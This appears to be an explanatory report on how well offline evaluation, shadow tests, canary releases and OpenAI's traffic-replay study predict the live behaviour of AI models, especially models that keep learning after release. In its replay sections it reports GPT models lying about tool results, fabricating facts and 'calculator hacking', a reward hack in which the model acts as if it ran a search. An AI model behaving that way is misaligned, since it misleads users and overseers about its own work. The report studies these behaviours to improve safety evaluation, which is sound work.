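# Whether Offline and Shadow Tests Predict How a Continually Learning Model Behaves After Release

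## What a test before release predicts, and what changes when the model keeps learning

Engineers usually test a new version of a software product before relying on it, and traders do the same with a new strategy. They run it on recorded data, silently beside the version already in use, or on a small share of real users, and treat the result as a forecast of how it will behave in full use. The forecast assumes that what they tested is what will run, which is not true of a machine-learning model that keeps learning from its users after release.

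*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a blog post by the researcher Fazl Barez for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a hypothetical coding assistant called CodeBot. In January, CodeBot refuses evaluators' requests to write malware and writes secure code by default, so the company releases it. After release, its parameters (the numbers inside the model that determine its outputs) shift a little whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. Some of these programmers are security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for good reason. Others object when CodeBot refuses a request, and many of them turn out to have a legitimate need. By June, CodeBot knows more about breaking into software and refuses less often, so the January results no longer describe it, even though nobody attacked it or decided to change it.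 Because the case is hypothetical, it shows how such a shift could happen but not how large it would be in practice.

### The tests, roughly in the order a team would run them

Offline evaluation covers any test that engineers run on recorded or constructed data without showing users the model's output. For CodeBot, engineers might use a thousand prompts, including some requests for malware, and have a grader mark each answer, with those marks as the only outcome.

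Traffic replay is an offline evaluation that runs a new system on recorded inputs and examines its outputs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the form used at OpenAI. The researchers take a real conversation with an earlier model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A grader then checks that reply for misbehaviour. Because no user receives the reply, the researchers can't learn how the user would have answered it. OpenAI has begun to use the method in its safety reviews, according to the company's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

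Log-matching replay suits algorithms that choose among options, such as one that picks a news story for each visitor to a website. The log records which story the site showed each visitor and whether they clicked. Engineers run the new algorithm on the same visits and keep only the records where it picks the story the visitor saw. They discard the rest because nobody knows whether those visitors would have clicked the story it picked. The remaining clicks are real reactions to choices the new algorithm would have made, although none of its choices were shown to visitors.

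Traders test a strategy offline with a backtest, which simulates it on past market data and calculates a hypothetical profit. The simulated orders never reach an exchange, so the recorded prices don't reflect how the market would have responded to them.

In a shadow test, the new system runs on copies of live inputs while users see only the current system's outputs. *Shadow Testing*, a guide in Microsoft's engineering playbook, tells engineers to compare the two systems' responses. They can see crashes, delays and disagreements, but not whether users would have preferred the new answers. They often cannot tell which of two conflicting answers was right either, because shadow results come without labels, according to the documentation of ezrules, a tool for testing decision rules.

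A canary release is the first of these steps in which new outputs reach people. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's workbook on running large services, describes it as deploying a change to part of a service for a limited time and evaluating it before going further. The part with the change is the canary, and the rest is the control. Google exposes real users to the change because a test environment never matches the live service exactly and tests probably miss some situations. Engineers can then observe real errors and reactions, though only from a small group and for a short time.

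An A/B test assigns users at random to two versions and compares how the two groups behave. Both versions' outputs reach users, so the team can observe which suggestions they accept, what they buy and whether they come back. Google treats canarying as effectively a kind of A/B test, though the two serve different purposes. *Canary Release*, a note on Martin Fowler's software-engineering website, points out that an A/B test can take days to reach statistical significance, while engineers want a canary finished within minutes or hours.

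In research on continual learning, "replay" often means a training method in which engineers mix old examples into new training so that a network keeps its earlier skills. The benchmark paper *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) both use the word this way. Below, "replay" always means a test.

### What counts as learning after release

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts learning after release by where the system stores what it learns. On the first level, information builds up in the context window (the text a language model can take into account at once) and disappears when the session ends. If a programmer tells CodeBot that the team indents with tabs, it will use tabs until the programmer closes the session. On the second level, the system writes to an external store and reads from it in later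 sessions. Chatbot memory and the "skill" files in which agents save procedures both work this way. On the third level, experience changes the model's parameters. One product can combine all three levels. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions that a developer releases and one-off retraining that a user starts, because somebody makes those changes deliberately.

Barez uses a narrower definition in the Oxford post, counting only changes to a model's parameters as continual learning and explicitly excluding chat memory and document retrieval. He separates them because an engineer can delete a stored document that causes harm, but nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's parameters. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* takes the same view and compares a chatbot with memory to the amnesiac in the film *Memento*, who can only check his notes.

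Other researchers use the term more broadly. *Continual Learning Exam* accepts a change to the parameters, the stored state or both. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes capability as moving outward from the parameters to external memory and then to the context window. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) observes that the field now largely treats the subject as context management. Barez himself co-wrote the paper with the three levels, which gives some idea of how unsettled the term's meaning is.

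*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) also calls for evidence that a gain lasts, that the system can revise it and that it carries over to new tasks, because a system may store facts accurately and never use them in a later decision. This standard is sensible for judging whether a system has learned something useful, but it is too high for forecasting behaviour, because a stored note that makes CodeBot worse matters at least as much as one that makes it better.

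Here, a "continually learning model" is one whose behaviour changes with what it encounters in use, and whose changes persist across sessions through stored memory or changed parameters. The definition includes memory because a forecast has to account for any such change, and stored memory can alter the response to the same request a month later even if every parameter stays fixed. In a "frozen model", neither the memory nor the parameters change during use. A chatbot that adapts within one conversation and then forgets it counts as frozen here, although Pacchiardi and colleagues would place it on their first level.

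### The release gap and the drift gap

Write θ_t for the state of a model at time t, meaning everything that carries over from one session to the next, parameters and stored memory alike. An update rule U takes that state and some new data D_t and produces the next state:

θ_(t+1) = U(θ_t, D_t)

*Continual Learning Exam* gives the parameters and the stored memory separate symbols, but its equation has the same form. For a frozen model, U returns θ_t. A snapshot is the exact state at one moment, such as θ_0 on the day of release. A checkpoint is a snapshot that engineers have saved to test, release or restore.

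The data D_t depend on what the model did. If CodeBot recommends a certain library and the programmer adopts it, the next day's questions will concern that library. If CodeBot refuses a request, the programmer may reword it. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that an agent can even choose its own next input, for instance by deciding which tool to call. The dependence builds up over time, since θ_2 depends on D_1, which depends on θ_1, which depends on D_0. A log from last year's model therefore contains data that model helped produce, and a new model would have produced somewhat different data. Two copies of CodeBot that start from the same θ_0 in two companies will also diverge.

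The error of a test before release has two parts. The release gap is the difference between a snapshot's test result and its behaviour in live use. The drift gap is the difference between the snapshot's live behaviour and that of the model after further learning.

Suppose CodeBot's tests in January find 10 insecure suggestions per 1,000. The rate is 13 in its first week of live use and 22 in June, so the January figure is too low by 12 in June. If users ask for the same kinds of things in June as in January, the release gap accounts for 3 of the 12 and the drift gap for 9.

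Users may well ask for different things in June than in January, though. Engineers can check by keeping the January checkpoint and running it on a share of June's traffic. Suppose it makes 15 insecure suggestions per 1,000. The release gap is then 5 and the drift gap 7, so 2 of the 9 points that looked like an effect of learning came from a change in what users asked for. A team that has not kept the checkpoint cannot separate the two effects. The two gaps can also cancel. If users' requests had stayed the same and learning had brought CodeBot's rate down to 10 by June, the January test would have seemed to predict that rate perfectly, despite a release gap of 3 and a drift gap of minus 3.

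A frozen model has no drift gap, so comparing its test results with its live behaviour measures only the release gap. More representative prompts or more realistic simulated tools can narrow that gap. They don't reduce the drift gap, because even a perfect test of θ_0 doesn't measure how later learning changes the model.

### Three ways to score a forecast

Predictive validity is how closely a test's result matches later measurements in live use. Williams and colleagues scored their traffic replays in several ways, and the scores measure different things.

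The easiest standard to meet is predicting direction, meaning whether the behaviour becomes more or less common than under the previous model. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose live rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 84 per cent of cases. On the narrower set where the researchers could compare replay with prompts chosen for having caused trouble before, replay was right 92 per cent of the time, while those prompts were right 54 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance.

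Correlation measures whether the behaviours predicted to be more common are in fact more common. Across 60 pairs of a misbehaviour and a release, Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. The correlation could be this high even if every prediction were ten times too low, because dividing all the predictions by ten would not change it. A forecast that only repeated the previous model's rates would probably also correlate well when some misbehaviours are hundreds of times more common than others.

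The strictest score is the factor by which a predicted rate misses the true one. Williams and colleagues divide the larger of the two rates by the smaller, so predicting half the true rate or double it is a miss by a factor of 2. Their worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (gaming the training signal instead of doing the task) that had appeared in GPT-5.1. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and the live rate was 35.2, a miss by a factor of 21. Because a rate of zero would make the ratio infinite, they estimate the rate for K cases in N conversations as (K + ½)/(N + 1). Zero cases in 100,000 conversations then counts as a rate of about half a case per 100,000.

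CodeBot's figures show how a forecast that was good at release can become wrong as the model keeps learning. Suppose that the previous assistant made 15 insecure suggestions per 1,000. The test result of 10 predicted an improvement, and the first week's rate of 13 was an improvement, though 1.3 times the forecast. A team that checked its forecast only in that week would have recorded a success. By June the rate was 22, which is 2.2 times the forecast and worse than the previous assistant's rate.

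### Testing a snapshot and testing an update rule

In most evaluations, engineers hold θ_0 fixed and measure what it does. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote abstract, notes that many existing evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single static model. O'Reilly's *Continual Learning and Test in Production*, a chapter from a textbook on designing machine-learning systems, says that a fixed test set is not enough for a model that engineers keep retraining to suit a changing environment, and recommends further tests on live data.

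To test an update rule U, engineers start from θ_0, feed U a stream of data, and examine the resulting states at intervals. They repeat this with other streams, because one stream shows only one of the models that θ_0 could become. The results describe a range of possible outcomes. For example, after six months with users of a certain kind, the rate of insecure suggestions stayed below 15 per 1,000 in 95 out of 100 runs. A snapshot can pass its own test and still have an update rule that badly degrades it within weeks. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluation to centre on how a model changes as it learns, but they consider it infeasible to retest a general-purpose system after every update when it learns separately for each user.

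*Continual Learning Exam* is partly a test of this second kind. It ran 17 combinations of language model and agent software through a fixed sequence of 120 professional tasks. Each task had five levels, and an agent had to pass one to unlock the next. The models' parameters stayed fixed, but the agents kept their memories and skills from task to task, so a score late in the sequence reflects both the released model and what the agent retained. The best combination, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the levels. However, every system was given the same tasks in the same order, whereas a deployed assistant learns from whatever tasks its own users give it.

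### Which deployed systems learn in late 2026

The best-known chatbots and agents appear to learn through memory rather than through changes to their parameters. Transformer reported in January 2026 that developers freeze the weights of their most advanced models at release and that Claude keeps its memories of chats in a separate database. Later in the year, Pacchiardi and colleagues described memory features as already in wide use and changes to parameters after release as a subject of research. *Continual Learning Exam*, from October, names Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex as agents that follow set procedures for storing memories and skills, with some freedom to choose what to keep. This report counts these products as continually learning models, even though their parameters stay fixed between releases, unless the user has switched memory off.

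Changes to parameters are more common in specialised products. Inc. Russia reports that the start-up Trajectory sells a platform that automatically retrains an open model on feedback it collects from a customer's product. Harvey and Rogo use the platform to teach models the finer points of contract analysis and company valuation. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has retrained its own model on live use as often as every five hours. If engineers test each retrained model before users receive it, each update is an ordinary release with its own release gap. Otherwise, users have a newer model than the one last tested, and the drift gap grows with every update.

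## Running shadow tests and canary releases on software that does not learn

Ordinary software stays the same between releases, so, like a frozen model, it has a release gap but no drift gap. Engineers developed shadow tests and canary releases for such software, and it is reasonable to expect them to work no better on a model that keeps learning.

### How to run a shadow test

For example, engineers at an online shop might rewrite a program that takes a product number and returns a price, and want to know whether it still gives the right prices. They can put a proxy, a program that passes messages along, between the customers and the current version. The proxy sends each request to both versions but returns only the current version's answer. Google calls this copying "traffic teeing". Microsoft recommends Diffy, a tool from Twitter that copies the requests and compares the responses.

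Next, the engineers have to stop the new version from acting on the copies. If a copied request is an order, the new version could charge the customer's card a second time. Google warns that artificial traffic can similarly lead a billing system to charge real customers. Engineers can replace the payment company with a stand-in that accepts every charge and does nothing, and send anything the new version writes to a separate database. However, the test then doesn't cover the code that deals with the real payment company.

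The proxy gives each request an identifier so that the two versions' outputs can be paired. Both versions record the identifier with their answer, the time they took and any error. Many of the differences between paired answers will be noise, because a response may contain the time of day or a random session number, or list products in no fixed order. Engineers can measure this noise by sending the same requests to a second copy of the current version. Suppose the answers from the two copies differ on 300 of 10,000 requests, and only in the time of day. The new version's answers differ from the current version's on 420 requests, and 120 of those differ in the price. Those 120 differences are real, and engineers have to review them because the new version may have corrected an old mistake rather than made a new one.

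Diffy's developers treat two versions as equivalent if they give similar responses to a large and diverse enough set of requests. It is hard to know when a set is diverse enough. For example, a week of traffic copied in October contains no Christmas discount codes, so the test will miss any fault in how the new version handles them.

### What a shadow test leaves out

A shadow test reveals crashes, delays and disagreements between the old and new versions, and shows whether the new version can handle the real volume of requests. It works best when both versions are supposed to give the same answers. If engineers change how an online shop ranks its search results, for example, the two versions will disagree on nearly every request, and the engineers will learn little from comparing them.

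In a shadow test, customers see and respond to only the current version's output. If the new version quotes £12 for a lamp and the current one quotes £10, a customer who would have left at £12 stays and goes to the checkout. The new version then receives a copy of a checkout request it would not have received in live use.

Later steps can also fail for reasons unrelated to the new version's quality. Suppose the current version opens basket 501 for a customer and the new version, writing to its own database, opens basket 502. The customer's next request adds a lamp to basket 501. The new version has no such basket and returns an error that no customer would see after release. Engineers can prevent this by copying the current version's data into the new version's database before every request, but then they never see how the new version handles the results of its own earlier answers.

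Shadow testing can be relied on to leave the live service unaffected only where the current and new versions share nothing. Microsoft claims that it has no impact on the live service, but Google is more cautious, because versions that share anything can affect each other. Google's example is a shared cache, which stores recent answers so that a program doesn't have to work them out again. The current version's requests fill the cache, so the new version finds its answers there and looks faster than it would alone. The new version can also affect the current one. If both query the same database, the copied requests add to its load and may slow it down for real customers.

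Few companies seem to run shadow tests. For *We're Doing It Live*, Schermann, Cito and colleagues interviewed 31 developers and release engineers from 27 companies, and only one ran shadow tests the way Facebook pioneered. Another said his company didn't have enough traffic for them. These researchers, Google and Microsoft don't report how often a shadow test's result agreed with what happened after release, so the case for shadow testing rests on its logic and on its use by some large firms. To measure this for its own software, a team can save the list of differences from each shadow test and later check how many of the faults found in live use were on it.

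### How to run a canary release

A canary release serves real customers, so some of them will encounter the new version's faults. Google demonstrates this with a sample application that fails on 20 per cent of the requests it receives. If engineers send it 5 per cent of the traffic, 1 per cent of all requests fail, compared with 20 per cent if they release it everywhere at once. Google advises choosing the canary's share of traffic with the service's "error budget" in mind, which is the amount of failure its reliability target allows. A service that aims to answer 99.9 per cent of requests may fail on 0.1 per cent, so even this small canary would cause failures at ten times the permitted rate.

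The control group should run the old version at the same time as the canary. If engineers replace the whole service on Monday and compare it with the weekend before, they can't separate the effect of the new version from the difference between weekday and weekend customers. They should also measure the two groups separately, because a 20 per cent failure rate in the canary may look like ordinary trouble if it shows up only as a 1 per cent failure rate overall.

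A control group doesn't remove every outside influence. If the canary overloads a database that both groups use, both slow down and the difference between them stays small. If a customer's first request goes to the canary and the next to the control, the canary's answer can also change what the control has to handle. One company studied by Schermann and colleagues set a cookie so that each user always got the same version. Google recommends checking both groups against fixed limits as well as against each other, which would catch the overloaded database.

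Google suggests using perhaps a dozen metrics at most, chosen because they best indicate problems users would notice. For a web service, these are usually error codes and response times. Processor use is a poor choice because it can rise without affecting users. Error codes also need careful interpretation, since a burst of "page not found" errors may mean the server has lost a page or only that somebody posted a broken link on a popular forum.

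How long a canary should run depends partly on how often the team releases. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, so a team that releases daily cannot let each one run for a week. A canary that runs only at night will probably miss faults that appear under heavy load. A canary for a video-encoding system has to last at least as long as one encoding job. The metrics must also fit the duration. If a 30-minute canary relies on a count of errors over the past hour, errors from before the canary started can cause engineers to reject a sound release.

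Finally, before the canary starts, the engineers should set a rollback rule for how far the canary may differ from the control before the release tool restores the old version or alerts a person. Google also describes canaries that grow in stages. The first stage is very small, and engineers watch only for crashes and failed requests. If the new version passes, they give it more traffic so they can use metrics that are too noisy in a small group.

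### How much traffic a canary needs

If a service receives R requests an hour, the canary gets a share s of them for h hours, and a fraction p of requests produce an error, the expected number of errors in the canary is:

R × s × h × p

Suppose the service receives 1,000,000 requests an hour and the canary takes 1 per cent of them, or 10,000. The old version fails on 0.1 per cent of requests and the new one on 0.2 per cent. After an hour, engineers should expect about 20 errors from the canary, where the old version would have produced about 10. The control handles the other 990,000 requests and returns about 990 errors, which gives engineers a quite precise estimate of the normal error rate.

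The canary's error count varies by chance, however. If errors occur independently, one hour is nearly enough to tell the versions apart. A rule that rejects any release with at least 17 errors in that hour would wrongly stop a version no worse than the old one about 3 per cent of the time and catch the faulty version about 78 per cent of the time. Two hours are comfortably enough. The expected counts are then 20 for a sound release and 40 for the faulty one, and a rule that rejects at 30 would wrongly stop the sound release about 2 per cent of the time and catch the faulty one more than 95 per cent of the time.

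Each added metric raises the chance of a false alarm. With 12 independent metrics, each with a 3 per cent false alarm rate, about 30 per cent of sound releases would fail at least one. Engineers who track many metrics therefore need a stricter limit on each, which means they need more traffic or time to catch the same fault.

Rare faults take far longer to find. A fault that occurs once in a million requests will occur in this canary about once every 100 hours, or a little over four days. There is a 37 per cent chance that it won't appear in the first 100 hours, and engineers would have to wait about 300 hours to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. After a full release, it would occur about once an hour. Even if the fault does occur in the canary, engineers are unlikely to notice it unless it causes something distinctive, such as a crash, because the canary will have returned about 1,000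 ordinary errors in its first 100 hours.

### What Google and Microsoft report about their canaries

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the shared program that Google uses to compare canaries with controls, which evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day. A release tool specifies which machines run the new version, which run the old one and what period to compare. The program runs a set of statistical checks and returns PASS or FAIL, and a single failed check is normally enough for a FAIL. It needs at least five minutes of data. In the example above, the canary would receive about 830 requests in five minutes and produce one or two errors, too few to detect a doubling of the error rate from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. A version that failed on 20 per cent of requests would produce about 170 errors in the same time.

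Some programs fail certain checks at every release even though nothing is wrong, so the service records each program's past results and disregards failures that match them. Although the software under test is fixed, the test learns, which causes both missed faults and false alarms. If engineers assume a FAIL is a false alarm and keep retrying, the service eventually treats a dangerous fault as normal. It can also rely too heavily on one location's history, so a new version that takes twice as long but does much better work may fail again in each place engineers release it. Engineers have also ignored correct FAILs and released broken software.

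Davidovič and Beyer estimate that the service has probably prevented hundreds of outages serious enough to require a formal review, and that such reviews are noticeably more common in groups that don't use it. They give no rate of false alarms or missed faults, and groups that skip the service may be less careful in other ways. The team considered letting some failed releases through to see how much damage they did, but expected outages to vary too much for a clear answer. Instead, they searched reviews of large outages for ones the service could have stopped. This method finds serious misses but not false alarms.

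*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that monitors releases across Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Each update goes through three smaller environments, called Stage, Canary and Pilot, before it reaches the main production regions. Gandalf checks for faults that appear where and when an update has just arrived, and signals the release tool to stop the update if it finds them.

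Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software that hosts customers' virtual machines. Of the updates it identified as causing failures, 92.4 per cent actually did. Li and colleagues also report that it caught 100 per cent of faulty updates, by which they mean that no faulty update caused a high-impact outage. Smaller faults could have gone undetected without lowering the figure. Gandalf also stopped 99.2 per cent of suspicious updates before they reached production, but "suspicious" covers only the updates it detected.

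For the services that manage Azure's infrastructure, the paper gives enough counts to check the result. Gandalf judged more than 1,200 regional releases and raised 39 alarms, of which 2 were false. It missed 2 real faults, so it caught 37 of the 39 real faults, or about 95 per cent, although Li and colleagues report 99.8 per cent. Their figure is close to the share of all releases in which Gandalf did not miss a fault, which may be how they arrived at it. Ninety-five per cent is still a good result, but it comes from Microsoft's assessment of its own system and counts only the faults that Microsoft found.

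Both companies have far more traffic and better tools than most teams. In February 2016, Schermann and colleagues surveyed 187 practitioners, and 63 per cent ran no canaries, shadow tests or gradual releases to look for faults. The real share was probably higher, because people interested in the subject were more likely to answer. Of those who ran none, 57 per cent cited the way their software was built and 39 per cent cited having too few customers. In the study's interviews, most of the people who ran canaries judged them by experience, for instance by whether a graph looked higher than usual. Some canaries lasted five minutes and few lasted more than two weeks. The survey is ten years old and practice may well have improved since, but "passed its canary" can still describe very different tests.

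### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million because one of its eight order-routing servers was running different code from the rest. This account follows the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

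The servers split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. They still held the code for Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When Power Peg was in use, a counter stopped it once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In 2012, its engineers wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to open on 1 August. They reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on, and planned to delete the old code at the same time.

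Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it. While processing 212 customer orders, it sent millions of orders to the market and traded 397 million shares in 45 minutes.

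Knight released its code in stages, as in a canary release, but this gave no protection. The programme did not open until 1 August, so live orders in the preceding days probably never carried the flag. If so, even a careful comparison of the eight servers would have shown nothing wrong. Before the market opened on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that referred to the error and named Power Peg. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts. A control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have caught the fault without a canary, but the SEC found that Knight had none.

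The attempted rollback made matters worse. Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and the flagged orders then switched on Power Peg there too. Rollback rules rely on the old version being safe, but Knight's was safe only as long as no order carried the flag. A smaller accident of the same kind happened at a company interviewed by Schermann and colleagues. Somebody accidentally flipped a feature toggle, a similar switch in a program's code, and reactivated dead code. The company then cut back on its toggles.

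### When these tests predict well

The code that goes live has to be identical to the code that engineers tested. At Knight, tests of the new code could have been accurate for seven servers and still missed the eighth, which was not running it. Engineers can guard against this by computing a fingerprint of the program on every server and comparing it with the tested version's. The environment also matters, since Li and colleagues found that many of the faults Gandalf caught arose when new code ran with hardware, operating systems or libraries that differed from those in the tests. One update passed every early stage and failed only in a region in southern France, where it exposed a fault in another component.

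The traffic in the test also has to resemble the traffic after release. Some companies in the study by Schermann and colleagues released new versions first to their own staff or to friendly customers they had picked. These people may use the product differently from other users and tolerate more problems, so a good result among them is weaker evidence than one from a random 1 per cent of users.

Software's behaviour after release is easiest to predict when it keeps little memory of the past. A program that calculates a price from the product number and a fixed price list will give the same answer on its first day and its hundredth. Stored files, accounts and caches make later behaviour depend on earlier events, even when the code is fixed, and a model that learns from its users depends on earlier events far more. On Azure, a faulty update deleted an important folder without causing an immediate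 failure. When a customer later updated an operating system that needed the folder, the machine failed, and Gandalf, Azure's deployment monitoring system, wrongly attributed the failure to the customer's update.

A test also misses faults that appear only after it ends, and extra traffic does not help when a fault takes time to develop. Li and colleagues report that most catastrophic problems on Azure appear within an hour of an update, which is encouraging for short canaries. But after one update to Azure's networking software, machines in the Canary environment crashed only between 24 and 72 hours later, so a one-day canary would have missed the fault. Gandalf caught it because it runs a slower check over 30 days as well as a quick check of the first hour.

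## Replaying recorded conversations to predict a fixed language model

A test can mispredict how even a frozen language model will behave, because users ask for things that no engineer thought to try. Traffic replay addresses this by using real conversations instead of invented prompts. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well it predicts by forecasting how often new models in the GPT-5 series would misbehave and later counting how often they did. Their study therefore directly measures the release gap.

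### From recorded conversations to a forecast

The researchers draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model and cut each conversation off after the chosen message. They call what remains the prefix, which can range from a single question to a long exchange.

The candidate model then writes the next reply in an environment built to resemble the live service. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking, and the researchers add any it finds to their list. For each kind on the list, they use a fixed grader, which in this study is GPT-5 Thinking with a written description of what to look for. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast rate of that kind of misbehaviour.

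After the release, they run the same graders on live conversations with the new model, which makes the comparison fairer. If a grader misses a third of all cases, it lowers the forecast and the live rate by about the same proportion, so they can still check the forecast even though both are too low.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven involved disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The researchers left out conversations with attached files and those from business customers, OpenAI staff and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the results describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

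The researchers made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts before seeing the outcome. They analyzed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, after those models had been in use. They filed their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed revised forecasts on 20 April, well after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the live results.

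### How close the forecasts came

Replay predicted the correct direction in 12 of 13 cases (92 per cent), while prompts that had caused trouble before did so in 7 (54 per cent). Three of the troublesome prompts' six failures concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the prompts predicted no change and the researchers counted that as wrong. Without those three cases, replay's lead is much smaller, at 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10.

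The 13 cases are those in which the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and nobody can identify them before a release. Over all 27 comparisons, replay was right 20 times and the prompts 16 times. Among the 14 smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and the prompts 9. A team deciding on a release could instead look at the cases where replay predicts a large change. Going by the published rates, replay predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 cases and had the direction right in 10 of them, which is still a useful record.

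OpenAI reports that the median forecast missed the live rate by a factor of 1.5. The table lists six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 to show how much the misses varied. Rates are in cases per 100,000 replies, and the last two columns give the factor by which each prediction missed.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live | Miss by replay | Miss by assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
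| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

Replay predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport the results of its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, an increase nobody could have predicted from GPT-5.2's rate alone. But it also predicted that calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator and behaves as though it had run a search, would nearly vanish, when in fact it tripled. The forecast was too low for 8 of the 11 kinds of disallowed or harmful content, which is a more dangerous error for a safety team than a forecast that is too high.

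The last column is a demanding standard, because assuming that nothing will change costs nothing. To compare the two methods over all 20 behaviours, the researchers scored each predicted rate p against the K cases they found in N live replies:

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score means the prediction made the actual count less surprising. Replay had the lower score for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse than that of the old rates. The test gave p = 0.66, meaning if neither method were better, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to replay about two times in three.

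This scoring gives most weight to common behaviours, and three of them largely decided the outcome. Replay was much more accurate than the old rate on lying about tools, but much less accurate on fabricated facts and calculator hacking. Replay would have had the better average if fabricated facts were excluded. Williams and colleagues attribute the result partly to many rates changing little between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Replay had a smaller error than the old rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less.

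Replay predicted better than the troublesome prompts did, but the evidence is weaker than the final p = 0.047 suggests. The same test gave p = 0.13 with the forecasts filed before the release and p = 0.006 with the revised forecasts. The researchers then corrected a mistake in the rates they had estimated from the troublesome prompts, which raised the value to 0.047. Because they made the correction after seeing the results, they do not describe the final test as confirmation.

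OpenAI also does not expect replay to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a replay of a million. When the researchers retrospectively replayed conversations with GPT-5.1, the audit found calculator hacking, which was then new. This is encouraging, but it is the audit's only such success, and the behaviour was fairly common.

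### Where the error came from

A forecast can fail because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the test environment differs from the live one. The researchers separated these causes with one extra measurement. Write r(X→Y) for the rate of misbehaviour when model X continues conversations recorded with model Y. The forecast for GPT-5.4 is r(5.4→5.2). Once GPT-5.4 was in use, they could also replay it on its own conversations, which gives r(5.4→5.4). The overall miss is then the product of two ratios:

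r(5.4→5.2) / live rate = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / live rate]

The first ratio holds the model and test environment fixed and varies only the recorded conversations, so it measures the shift in prefixes. The second holds the model and the source of the conversations fixed and varies only the environment. The two effects can cancel out, so a forecast can look perfect when older conversations double the predicted rate and an unrealistic environment halves it.

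The environment caused most of the largest misses. Williams and colleagues estimate that in a perfect environment their worst miss would have been a factor of about 2.5. Replay underestimated calculator hacking 21-fold, so by that estimate the environment accounts for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main fault, which they have since fixed, was that they generated replies with different software from the live service's. If so, better engineering should prevent many of the worst misses, although nobody has yet shown this with a new set of scored forecasts.

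Before a release, an engineer can estimate the environment's share of the forecast error by replaying the current model on its own conversations and comparing the result with its live rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, includes this check for GPT-5.5. The replayed and live rates differed by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for deceptive behaviour. A large difference for one behaviour is a good reason to distrust the forecast for that behaviour in the new model.

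The prefixes shifted only slightly, but the setting was favourable because the models followed one another within months in the same product. The researchers warn against expecting a similarly small shift after a large change in what a model can do. A new tool, for instance, would bring requests that no older conversation contains.

They also compared rates from week to week during each model's deployment. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median difference between successive models, although the largest differences were between models. They therefore suggest using the most recent conversations. However, OpenAI also changed the models' system prompts (standing instructions that users do not see) and made other adjustments during these deployments, so the weekly variation does not come only from what users asked. A model with fixed parameters can therefore behave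 differently over time because someone edited its instructions.

### Why the replay stops after one reply

Suppose a programmer asked an older assistant for a function that reads a file. The assistant wrote it, and the programmer's next message was "Now add a test for it." In the replay, the new model instead asks which file format the programmer uses. The recorded message no longer makes sense because there is no function to test. To continue, the researchers would have to either give the model a message that nobody would have sent or invent the programmer's answer. They avoid this problem by grading only one reply.

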